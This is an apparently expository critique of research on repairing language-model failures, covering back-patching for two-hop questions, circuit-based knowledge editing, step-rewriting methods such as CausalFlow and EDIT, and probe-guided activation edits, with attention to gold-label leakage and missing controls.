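In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried a repair that doesn't supply the bridge entity. They think the model identifies Lennon in its early layers, at the word "Imagine", and attention then carries this to the last word, "is", where later layers look up his spouse. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the information may reach layers that don't hold the fact about his marriage.

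To follow the hops, the researchers used Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the state encodes. If the timing account is right, the bridge entity, Lennon, should become readable at a later layer when the model fails. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes. But of the six models tested, one showed a delay of only 0.2 layers, and in two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures.

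Back-patching tests the diagnosis by intervention:

1. Run the model on the question and save its state at one word in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and insert the saved state at the same word in an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Let the model carry on and write its answer.

The state then passes through the layers after 8 a second time. If it already contains Lennon, those layers may retrieve his wife on this second pass. The donor is the model's own failed run, so it can't bring in a correct answer as a successful run could.

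Biran and colleagues used questions where the model answered each hop correctly on its own but failed on the combination. They also removed questions with shortcuts, such as those where the prompt "The spouse of the performer is" produced "Yoko Ono". The last column of the table shows the number of ways to pick a later layer and an earlier one, which is L(L − 1)/2 for a model with L layers.

| Model | Failed questions | Repaired at "Imagine" | Repaired at "is" | Possible layer pairs |
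|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% | 496 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% | 780 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% | 496 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% | 3,160 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 630 |

### Hundreds of attempts per question

These rates count a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer. This scoring therefore uses the gold label to choose the site separately for each question, just as it would to choose the winning push in the toy model.

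Suppose a patch has a 3 per cent chance of hitting the right answer by accident. If an experimenter makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

With 496 independent attempts per question, a 0.11 per cent chance of accidental success on each would be enough to "repair" 41 per cent of questions.

Real attempts aren't independent. The states at layers 20 and 21 are usually similar, so copying either one to layer 8 will often have the same result. If the 50 attempts fell into ten groups of five that always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. If all 50 succeeded or failed together, it would be 3 per cent. We therefore can't work out how many repairs were luck from the number of layer pairs alone. LLaMA 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B version but a lower repair rate, so the number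 of attempts can't fully explain the results.

Accidental repairs could still be common, because the right answer may score only a little below the wrong one. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) tested Llama 2 7B on 568 prompts about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model chose the right person in 52.3 per cent of cases and the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, in 42.4 per cent. In the failures, late information about the bridge raised the right answer's score but raised the bridge's own score more. A patch that only weakened the bridge could therefore produce the right answer without correcting the timing.

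The any-pair rule also hides how many correct answers a particular patch would break. Biran and colleagues report that back-patching kept 100 per cent of correct answers, but an answer counted as kept if at least one of the available patches left it intact, and moving a state back by a single layer will often change very little.

The layers where the patches worked provide some better evidence for the timing account. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "is" succeeded most often when they moved a state from an upper layer to a low one, as the account predicts. But such a patch also changes more of the computation than one between nearby layers, so it may produce more accidental successes.

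Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. They expect chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its intermediate steps, to do far better. They treat the repair rates as strong support for the timing hypothesis, but the rates can't be strong support without an estimate of how often the search succeeds by luck.

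### Choosing the site in advance

One solution is to use one set of questions to choose a pair of layers, then test only that pair on new questions. Each new question then gets a single attempt, so a 3 per cent chance of getting the right answer by accident stays at 3 per cent. The experimenter can also count the right answers that the chosen patch makes wrong.

Another solution is a random-patch baseline, which repeats the full search with saved states that lack the relevant content, such as states from unrelated questions, rescaled to the size of the originals. Both searches then have the same number of chances to succeed by luck, and neighbouring attempts are correlated in both, so only the difference between their success rates can count as evidence for the diagnosis.

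In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) fixed the layers in advance, copying states from layer 15 to layer 8 in LLaMA 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which words to patch. They tested the method on 1,024 two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No edit | 18.45% |
| Auto-Patching | 23.63% |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 27.44% |

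The gain of 5.2 points equals about 6 per cent of the original failures, after subtracting any answers the patch broke. Biran and colleagues reported around 42 per cent for the same model. Some of the difference must come from the questions, because Jan and colleagues didn't restrict theirs to cases where the model knew both facts. But much of it may come from no longer searching over layers.

Jan and colleagues trained the classifier on records of which patches had produced the correct answer, and they don't make clear whether the test questions were new. Any leak probably matters little, because the classifier patched nearly every position in every question. It usually left out only one or two, such as the marker at the start of the text or a full stop, so the repair was almost a fixed edit applied to every input.

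*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) used back-patching on models that answer questions about images. These models do better when the same content is given as text, and their internal states for images resemble those for text only in later layers. The study moved the image states from later layers back to earlier ones, using the pair of layers that performed best in a sweep instead of choosing a pair for each question. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points, closing about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between images and text.

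Taking the best result from a sweep can still exaggerate the gain, but much less than choosing a site for each item. The study also back-patched text prompts to check whether extra processing alone would help. Text prompts gained less than images in roughly 79 per cent of cases, which suggests that extra processing does not fully explain the gains for images.

### Whether the timing is at fault

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, tested a similar timing hypothesis on ambiguous words. In one of their prompts, someone holding a fishing rod sees a bank, and the question is whether the bank is a geographical feature. They suggest that the model goes wrong when the question's tokens draw on the representation of "bank" before the earlier text has settled the word's meaning.

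The experimenters blocked attention to chosen parts of the prompt, five layers at a time. Blocking the clue about fishing lowered accuracy and blocking irrelevant sentences raised it, but both effects appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers. This supports the idea of a deadline, and the experimenters didn't need correct answers to decide where to intervene. They also tried back-patching and compared it with adding random noise, which helped only very slightly.

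For two-hop questions, Yu and colleagues only partly agree with the timing account. In their failed cases, the last word picked up the bridge information at about layer 28 of 32, so few layers remained to find the spouse. Those layers still raised the right answer's score, but it lost because the bridge entity's score rose even more. Yu and colleagues then built "back attention", an added connection that lets lower layers read states from higher ones, and report better accuracy in four language models on five datasets. Since training can shape such a connection to produce correct answers, the improvement is weaker evidence about the original fault than their comparison of failed and successful runs.

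Longer chains fit the account less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity did at the subject, at layer 5.6. They argue that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention selects among them. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so Lennon may well come before Ono. But a repair that depends on a strict order of hops might not work for longer questions.

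### Editing only the traced circuit

Memory injection and back-patching leave the model's weights unchanged. Changing the weights to install a new fact creates another two-hop problem, because a model can repeat the new fact but fail to use it, as happened after ROME edits. For example, a model edited to say that David Bowie performed "Imagine" should also name Bowie's wife, Iman, as the spouse of the song's performer.

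Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, blame the connections that carry a fact onwards, which ordinary edits leave alone. Their method, MCircKE, first traces a circuit, the set of connections that matter most for a task, and then trains only the weights inside it:

1. Write the two-hop question with its old answer, "Yoko Ono", and a second version that names a different song.
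2. Score every connection e by

   φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average gradient

Here x is the value carried by the connection in each version, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's loss is to that value. The average covers five points between the two versions.
3. Keep the connections with the largest scores, positive or negative. For GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues kept 4,000.
4. Train a small correction to each weight matrix W in the circuit, W_new = W + (α/r)BA, and freeze everything else. B and A are thin matrices, r limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its scale.

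The new fact enters in step 4, where the training example is equivalent to "The performer of Imagine is David Bowie". The standard version of MCircKE never receives "Iman", so the model has to connect the new performer with something it already knew. A correct two-hop answer is therefore more informative here than after a memory injection.

The tracing step gives MCircKE an advantage over ROME because it uses the same chain of relations that the benchmark tests afterwards. MCircKE's edit therefore uses the information that the next question will be about the performer's spouse, and ROME's doesn't. Tracing the circuit with the spouse and then asking for the performer's birthplace would remove this advantage. The advantage may be small, since Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap much more than random ones do, but they don't report that test.

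The table compares the accuracy of MCircKE, ROME, LoRA and CaKE on questions with two to four hops. LoRA trains similar small corrections throughout the model, while CaKE trains on extra multi-step examples built from the new fact.

| Model | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
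| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

The GPT-2 XL results may understate how well ROME can work. After ROME's edits, the model correctly answered only 61.5 per cent of direct questions about the edited fact, whereas Cao and colleagues measured 96 per cent for the same model on other edits. The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B is more even, because ROME and MCircKE scored 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on direct questions. On that model, MCircKE led by 7 points on multi-step questions.

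Zhao and colleagues also varied which parts of GPT-2 Large the training could change, using 1,000 cases.

| Parts that training could change | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| Traced circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

A restricted edit that beats an unrestricted one is good evidence that the choice of weights matters, since the unrestricted edit could have made the same changes. The random control is harder to interpret because GPT-2 Large has only 756 heads and MLPs, and 4,000 random connections would touch nearly all of them. That edit should therefore behave much like training the whole model, but it did much worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. A circuit of the same size traced from the direct question, "The performer of Imagine is", would be a more useful control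 for testing the claim about onward connections.

The measured side effects were small. After an MCircKE edit, scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.06 for ROME, 0.09 for CaKE and 0.34 for LoRA. Scores on a common-sense test changed by 0.24 per cent for MCircKE, 0.41 for ROME, 0.49 for CaKE and 1.24 for LoRA.

These tests are unlikely to catch damage close to the edit, such as the model now attributing Lennon's other songs to Bowie. The new weights apply to every prompt, and many facts share them because their circuits overlap. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and they leave open whether thousands of edits to the same connections would interfere with each other.

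## Giving agents the reference answer or the exact posterior

A researcher can supply the one intermediate step in a two-hop question, but an agent that browses the web or writes programs may take a dozen steps, and when it fails, often nobody knows which one went wrong. *CausalFlow* looks for the faulty step by giving a model the correct answer, having it rewrite the steps of a failed run one at a time, and checking whether the run then succeeds.

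### Rewriting one step at a time

For every step except the last, a language model proposes K replacements (three in the main experiments). The method puts each replacement into the run, redoes the later steps and checks the outcome. The Causal Responsibility Score of step i is

CRS(sᵢ) = max over k of 1[the run succeeds with replacement k at step i]

The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so one successful replacement is enough for a step to count as "responsible". If several replacements work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

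The experiments used four benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths problems), MBPP (short Python programs), SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) and MedBrowseComp (medical questions that need browsing). On MBPP, the method reruns the program against its tests. On the other three, a language model predicts or grades the outcome. Across all four, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent.

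Like the score in *ReplayRCA*, this score can credit a step other than the one that caused the failure. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 4 pens, throws away 6 broken pens and sells the rest for £2 each. An agent calculates 12 × 4 = 46, then 46 − 6 = 40, then 40 × 2 = £80. Correcting the first step gives the right answer, £84. So does rewriting the second step as 48 − 6 = 42, or the third as 42 × 2 = 84. All three steps score 1, although only the first contains a mistake. The preference for small edits doesn't help much, because the smallest rewrite of the third step is the false statement 40 × 2 = 84, which passes any check of the final number alone.

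### "For reference only"

The repair prompt gives the rewriting model the problem, the agent's wrong answer, the error logs and the gold answer. It labels the gold answer as "for reference only" and tells the model not to use it directly. According to *CausalFlow*, this instruction keeps the repairs valid as causal tests.

We can check that claim against an ablation in the same paper, in which the researchers removed the gold answer from the repair prompt and measured how often a single replacement succeeded.

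| Benchmark | Failed runs compared | With the answer | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA Hard | 21 | 62.6% | 41.4% | −21.24 |
| MedBrowseComp | 61 | 64.7% | 58.7% | −5.99 |
| MBPP | 68 | 54.3% | 60.6% | +6.37 |
| GSM8K | 98 | 60.9% | 61.4% | +0.55 |

Removing the answer eliminated a third of the successes on SealQA Hard, so the rewriting model had not ignored it. The model could have followed the instruction literally and still used the answer. For example, if a question asks which city hosted a conference and the answer is Leiden, the model can fix a vague search query by adding "Leiden". It never states the answer, but the next search will find it.

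The researchers explain the drop by saying that retrieval tasks have no strict automatic check to narrow the possible repairs, which makes the gold answer a stronger signal. That may well be true, but by explaining how the answer helps, they concede that the instruction didn't keep it out.

The size of the leak is much less certain. The ablation included only 21 SealQA Hard runs, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The loss of 6 points on MedBrowseComp is about as large as the gain on MBPP, and there is no obvious reason for the answer to do harm on MBPP, so differences of this size may be noise. The SealQA Hard runs in the ablation were also unusually easy to repair. With the answer available, 62.6 per cent of single replacements succeeded on them, whereas the main experiment repaired only 21.9 per cent of all SealQA Hard failures, even with three attempts at each step.

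The other two rows don't show that the instruction worked there either. For GSM8K, the researchers had to use a different model because their access to the original was limited. For MBPP, the prompt still included logs from the failed run, which may contain most of the information a programmer would get from the reference solution. A more direct test would put a wrong answer in the prompt, as in the toy model's label swap, and count how many repaired runs end with that answer.

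The leak also affects the comparison with other methods. On MedBrowseComp, this method raised accuracy from 30.8 to 61.6 per cent, while two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, without access to the gold answer, lowered it slightly. On MBPP, where access to the gold answer brought no benefit, one of those two methods repaired 80.3 per cent of failures, compared with 41.2 per cent for step-by-step rewriting. The paper presents the method as a way to repair agents in use, but an agent in use has no answer key to include in the prompt or to use in choosing which replacement worked. Choosing replacements item by item in this way is also what inflated the back-patching results.

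### Comparing the chosen step with a random one

In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also rewrite reasoning steps with access to the gold answer, but they include a control that makes the results more informative. They train a language model to mark exam answers against an official mark scheme. When the model awards the wrong mark, they look for the reasoning step that caused the error and rewrite it. If the new version leads to the right mark, they add it to the training data.

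To find the step, they stop the reasoning after each step k and read off the probability that the model gives to every possible mark. Let m̂ₖ be the average mark under those probabilities and m\* the gold mark. The improvement due to step k is

Δεₖ = |m̂ₖ₋₁ − m\*| − |m̂ₖ − m\*|

For example, if the gold mark is 4 and a step lowers the expected mark from 3.5 to 2, the improvement is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Wu and colleagues shortlist the steps with the most negative values. From this shortlist, they prioritise steps that seem poorly grounded, which they judge by hiding the mark scheme, the student's answer or the earlier reasoning and measuring how much harder the step becomes to predict.

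This procedure uses the gold mark in four places. The mark appears in the formula, the model uses it to draw up a checklist of marking points, and the rewriting prompt includes it with an instruction never to state it. The procedure also uses it to judge each rewrite, which passes if any of four fresh continuations reaches the gold mark.

The control rewrites a random step from a similar position in the reasoning. Position matters because late steps often add up the marks, so the total could be easier to change there. The table shows how often a rewrite succeeded on two sets of exam answers.

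| Step that the model rewrote | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|
| Random step, similar position | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| Largest shift away from the gold mark | 32.7% | 17.1% |
| Full method | 33.5% | 22.0% |

All three rows use the same rewriter, the same four continuations and the same filter, so the gold mark should help each about equally. The remaining difference, 5.4 points on History and 3.5 on Biology, is evidence of how much the choice of step matters. *CausalFlow* has no such comparison, so we can't tell how much of its success depends on choosing the right step.

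The comparison also shows that a single successful rewrite is weak evidence that the chosen step was at fault. Rewriting a random step succeeded three-quarters as often as rewriting the chosen one on History, and nine-tenths as often on Biology. If we treat the random rows as the success rate at a wrong step, a success on History multiplies the odds that the step was at fault by 22.0/16.6, or about 1.3. That would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 57 per cent. The true multiplier is probably somewhat higher, because a random step will sometimes be the faulty one.

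The results are less clear about which signal finds the fault. Ranking by the shift in expected mark accounts for most of the gain on Biology but almost none of it on History, and Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these rates. The ranking also requires the gold mark, so it can't find a grader's errors on new exam papers.

None of this is a problem for training, because the gold marks are ordinary training labels and the finished grader isn't given them when it marks new answers. Leaving out the search for the faulty step lowered the grader's agreement with human markers on unseen History questions from 0.863 to 0.820, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

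### Exact beliefs for a negotiator

A researcher can also give an agent accurate information about its situation without telling it what to do. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in TERMS-Bench, where a language model haggles over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated party has a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The model has to infer all three from offers and messages.

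Since Zhang and colleagues wrote the simulator's rules, they can compute the oracle posterior over these secrets. They compare four conditions. In the first, the model relies on its own inferences. In the second, it receives the exact posterior in every round. In the third, it learns the secrets themselves. The fourth replaces the model with a reference strategy computed by dynamic programming. If U is the average profit in each condition, the gap between the model and the reference splits into three parts:

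U(reference) − U(own) = [U(posterior) − U(own)] + [U(revealed) − U(posterior)] + [U(reference) − U(revealed)]

Zhang and colleagues attribute the first part to inference, the second to uncertainty and the third to control, meaning the choice of offers once nothing is hidden. The table gives each part as a percentage of the gap. The control figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 and the uncertainty figure for GPT-4o-mini are derived from the other two parts, since the three sum to 100%.

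| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

Giving agents the exact posterior helped surprisingly little. It closed 1 per cent of the gap for Opus 4.7 and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. The models' own beliefs had room for improvement, since none of the frontier models became more accurate over the ten rounds.

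This could be because the models' errors about the other party rarely affect the best offer, or because the models fail to turn a list of probabilities into better offers. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the models' stated beliefs to the reference strategy. If the strategy earned nearly as much with those beliefs as with the exact posterior, the errors would be harmless.

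The uncertainty column is harder to interpret because even an ideal negotiator would earn more after learning the seller's lowest acceptable price. Part of the gain is therefore the value of a secret that no real negotiator would have, and not evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the stronger models struggle to decide while the other party's secrets remain unresolved. Opus 4.7 beat the reference strategy when it knew the secrets, so its control figure is negative. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid on which they computed the reference.

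A leaked answer can explain a repair's success but not a failure like this one. The failure is still ambiguous, because the model may have trouble using the information in the form it receives. In the same tests, all 13 models did worse on average against parties whose wording honestly hinted at their stance than against parties whose wording revealed little. Information that would help an ideal reasoner can hurt a language model, so the gain from an exact posterior is only a rough ceiling on what better inference could achieve.

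### Supplying one stage of a task

In *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, Xu, Li and Ma (2026) supplied correct information at either of two stages, which makes the bottleneck easier to find. Each item in their test has 16 images. One shows a codebook that assigns a made-up two-letter code to each colour and each head shape. Another shows two cartoon characters holding different objects, and the other 14 are distractors. The question names two objects. The model must find the characters holding them, note each character's colour and head shape, look up the codes and write the two code names in the right order.

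The researchers then tested adding two texts to the prompt. One transcribes the whole codebook, and the other describes the two characters in the right order, for example "The character holding the cup is blue and has a triangle head." They ran every item with neither text, with each one alone and with both, keeping the images and the question the same. The table gives the share of 72 items that each model answered correctly in the required format.

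| Model | No added text | Codebook | Characters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 33.3% | 95.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8% | 18.1% | 95.8% | 100% |

Describing the characters raised average accuracy by 54.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 46.3 to 63.0. It fixed 119 answers and broke one. The codebook text fixed 14 and broke 27, mostly because the models stopped following the answer format. If the format is ignored, it fixed 19 and broke 18.

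The codebook condition is a useful but imperfect control. It also adds correct text just before the question, so extra text in that position can't by itself explain the gain. Xu and colleagues suggest also adding a matched irrelevant description, to separate the effect of the text's content from that of its convenient form and position.

The description doesn't contain the answer, because the codes change from item to item and the model still has to read them from the image. But the models can already do the remaining steps. When Xu and colleagues described the characters and asked only for the codes, the models were right between 91.7 and 100 per cent of the time. The description therefore comes close to determining the answer, which limits what we can learn from the repair about why the models failed.

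The experiment does establish that accuracy is lost somewhere between seeing the images and having a correct description of the two characters, not in the lookup. On these items, better perception of the characters could add at most about 55 points. Better reading of the codebook could add almost nothing until the model described the characters correctly. The 55-point limit assumes that a model would use its own description as well as it uses one written out in the prompt.

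The added description's success does not show why the models get the characters wrong. A model might look at the wrong image, pick the wrong character, misjudge a colour, give one character's colour to the other or forget the order. The description repairs all of these errors, so it is equally likely to succeed whichever one the model made. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have found a part of the task where the models fail, but not the smallest step that fails.

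They learned more by asking the models directly for the descriptions. The models described both characters correctly only 49.1 per cent of the time, although they got 72.9 per cent of the individual colours and shapes right. If errors in the four attributes were independent, all four would be right only 0.729⁴ = 28 per cent of the time, so the errors cluster, as they would if a model sometimes chose the wrong character and got several attributes wrong together. No model gave two correct descriptions in the wrong order, so confusion about order is an unlikely cause. When a model described the characters correctly, it answered the full question correctly 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 23.6 per cent when it didn't.

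These observations are better evidence about the fault than the repair is, because they record what the model itself worked out.

### Inserting a belief into the activations

Researchers can also insert a belief inside the network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* reports that inserting a chosen belief changed a flight-recommending model's recommendations, while inserting a random vector barely changed them. Over five rounds, a user with fixed but hidden preferences chooses among three flights that differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant should learn what the user cares about. The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian reasoner and the other trained on the users' actual choices.

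The vector for a belief, such as that the user likes low prices, was made by averaging the model's internal states over 500 examples where an ideal reasoner would hold that belief strongly. The edit covered 33 consecutive tokens, and an edit at one token and one layer had no effect.

The score gives equal weight to cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and cases where it shouldn't, so an edit that never changed the recommendation would score 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the choice-trained model 0.52.

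This is good evidence that the later layers of the Bayes-trained model use something like a belief about the user. It isn't evidence about how the model arrives at that belief, because the experimenters supplied it, using the ideal reasoner to choose the examples. A model that drew absurd conclusions from the user's choices could pass the same test if it acted on those conclusions. The researchers leave open how beliefs form.

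They began to address that question by restricting attention. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update its belief round by round, and to 0.68 when it could only gather all the evidence at once. The model may therefore rely more on gathering than on updating, but neither alone reproduced its normal performance.

The study also includes the kind of check that would help with the negotiation results. The researchers read each model's belief with a probe and calculated the best recommendation from it outside the model. For the Bayes-trained model, the calculated recommendations had an accuracy of 0.86, hardly better than the model's own 0.84. For the choice-trained model, they had an accuracy of 0.78 against the model's own 0.69, so this model holds information that it doesn't fully use. Its beliefs are also worse, since moving the Bayes-trained model's belief vectors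 into it raised its score on the injection test from 0.52 to 0.61.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Small models trained on artificial data, like the one Emneby and colleagues steered, allow a more exact version of this test. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from two simulated agents that respond to each other. An ideal observer would keep a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, and the researchers, using probes, found the two beliefs in separate parts of the residual stream.

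The researchers replaced the model's belief about one agent with the belief from a run on a different sequence, and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. They then compared the model's prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the model's original prediction and the Bayesian one. Blending the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions, so the model does more than switch between memorised outputs. However, the method didn't work for every process they tried.

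An edit that succeeds at this level still does not test how the model forms the belief. The edit begins after the model has read the sequence and finished its inference, and the layers that did that work affect the result only by providing the inserted state.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) adds a warning about the belief itself. He trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and grouped their activations into four clusters, one for each state. Replacing an activation with the centre of a cluster should make the model predict as if the process were in the corresponding state. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the correct one for that state, which is zero for a perfect match. The two rows differ in how clearly the visible symbols reveal the hidden state.

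| Clarity of the symbols | No edit | Right centre | Wrong centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |

The right centre helped and the wrong one didn't, although the edit was no longer selective when the symbols revealed very little. But a probe could read the ideal observer's belief almost as well from an untrained transformer as from the trained one. With clear symbols, the probe's error was 0.0291 for the trained model and 0.0319 for the untrained one. With medium clarity, the errors were 0.0246 and 0.0247. A probe that saw only the last four symbols did better than either. Much of the belief was therefore easy to recover from recent symbols, so decoding it from a trained model doesn't show that the model had learned to compute it.

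### Rescue and diagnosis

A method can rescue many failed runs and still be poor at identifying what went wrong. *CausalFlow* reports a precision of between 0.68 and 0.84 for the steps it blames, depending on the benchmark. It counts a blamed step as correct if some replacement there rescues the run, but that is also its condition for blaming the step, so the precision should be exactly 1. Perhaps the figures are lower because a second batch of replacements didn't always repeat the rescue. Whatever the reason, the precision only measures whether replacing a step rescues the run, because the researchers had no independent record of where each failure began.

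One of the paper's side experiments suggests that replacing a step can rescue a run even when that step didn't cause the failure. The researchers took 100 failed runs on GSM8K, containing 825 candidate steps, and tried five replacements at each step. At 615 of the steps, at least two replacements rescued the run. That average of more than six steps per run fits the example of the pens, where one mistake left three places for a rescue, but not the paper's statement that most repaired runs had only one or two responsible steps. The other benchmarks fit that statement better, with fewer than two such steps per run.

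Identifying the faulty step seems to be much harder than repairing the run. *CausalFlow* cites Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for attributing failures in groups of agents, on which the best models identified the right step from the logs only 14.2 per cent of the time. The agents and tasks were different, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 42.7 per cent of runs that the rewriting method repaired. To compare the two abilities, researchers could plant a known error in runs that would otherwise succeed, then measure how often a method repairs the run and how often it identifies the step with the error.

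## Repairing binding errors without the correct answer

Many of the repairs so far took the correct answer, or something close to it, from outside the model. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari built one that takes its target from the model's own activations (*Legible Failures*, 2026). They study binding, which means keeping track of which items in a prompt go together. A planning agent, for example, relies on binding to track which worker has which subtask.

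### The task and the edit

Each prompt in the repair experiment pairs six nouns with six action words, continues with 256 tokens of code-like filler, and ends with a query about one noun, such as "The task for clock is:". The pairs are new for every prompt, so the model can't have learned them in training. The model's answer is whichever of the six action words has the highest logit, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

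A probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and predicts the right action word. If its word differs from the model's, the edit pushes the state towards the probe's word:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × unit(μ_probe − μ_model)

Here h is the state and ‖h‖ is its length. Each μ is the average state over training prompts with a particular action word. μ_probe is the average for the word the probe reads, and μ_model is the average for the word the model was about to output. Since α is 0.5, the push is half as long as the state. The later layers then run again from the edited state.

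When the probe and the model agree, the two averages are the same, so the push is zero. The edit therefore needs no separate router to decide when to apply it, whereas the gated edits for tool choice needed one trained on past mistakes.

In an invented example, the prompt pairs "clock" with "fold" and another noun with "sort". The model scores "sort" at 8 and "fold" at 6, so it is about to answer wrongly, but the probe's output is "fold". If the state has length 10, the push has length 5. If the push raises "fold" and lowers "sort" equally, each score changes by 5/√2, or about 3.5. "Fold" now scores 9.5 and "sort" 4.5, so the model answers correctly.

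Now suppose the model correctly has "fold" ahead by 8 to 6, but the probe misreads the state as "sort". The edit then pushes towards "sort", which wins by 9.5 to 4.5, making a correct answer wrong. The table lists all the cases, assuming the push succeeds.

| Model's answer | Probe's word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sort (wrong) | fold | corrected |
| sort (wrong) | carry | another wrong answer |
| sort (wrong) | sort | no edit, still wrong |
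| fold (right) | sort | spoiled |
| fold (right) | fold | no edit, still right |

When the model's answer is right, a probe that disagrees with it must be wrong, so every edit to a right answer pushes the model towards a wrong word.

### Results on eight models

The eight models come from four families and have 1.4 to 14 billion parameters. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested each on 400 prompts they had not used to train the probe or choose the layer. The last two columns show the share of errors corrected by a push of the same length in a random direction, and by a push towards the correct word.

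| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Right answers kept | Random direction | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 5% | 94% |
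| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 18% | 100% |

The edit raised accuracy in every model, by an average of 16.8 points (95 per cent interval 6.6 to 28.0), but the number of correct answers it spoiled varied widely. On Pythia-1.4B, it corrected about 181 answers and spoiled about 9, while on Qwen2.5-1.5B it corrected about 84 and spoiled about 46. On Qwen2.5-14B, which was usually right to begin with, the edit corrected about 23 and spoiled about 20, so it was hardly worth using.

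The random pushes rarely corrected anything, so the direction matters. They also preserved only 71 to 96 per cent of right answers, which suggests that a push this large can do harm in any direction. The push towards the correct word necessarily preserved every right answer, because when the model is already right, the target is its own answer and the push is zero.

In another check, Ravulapalli and colleagues took the output direction for a target word, subtracted the direction for the word the model had given, and added the result at the last layer. This corrected at least 99 per cent of errors in every model, so the target must have been the correct word. The edit is the gold-label push from the toy model, and they use it only to confirm that their code works.

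Stronger pushes made little difference to most models and reduced the gain in two. With α at 2, Pythia-1.4B gained 45.3 points instead of 43.0, but Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.0 instead of 11.2. DeepSeek-Coder gained 1.5 instead of 4.0 and kept only 46 per cent of its correct answers.

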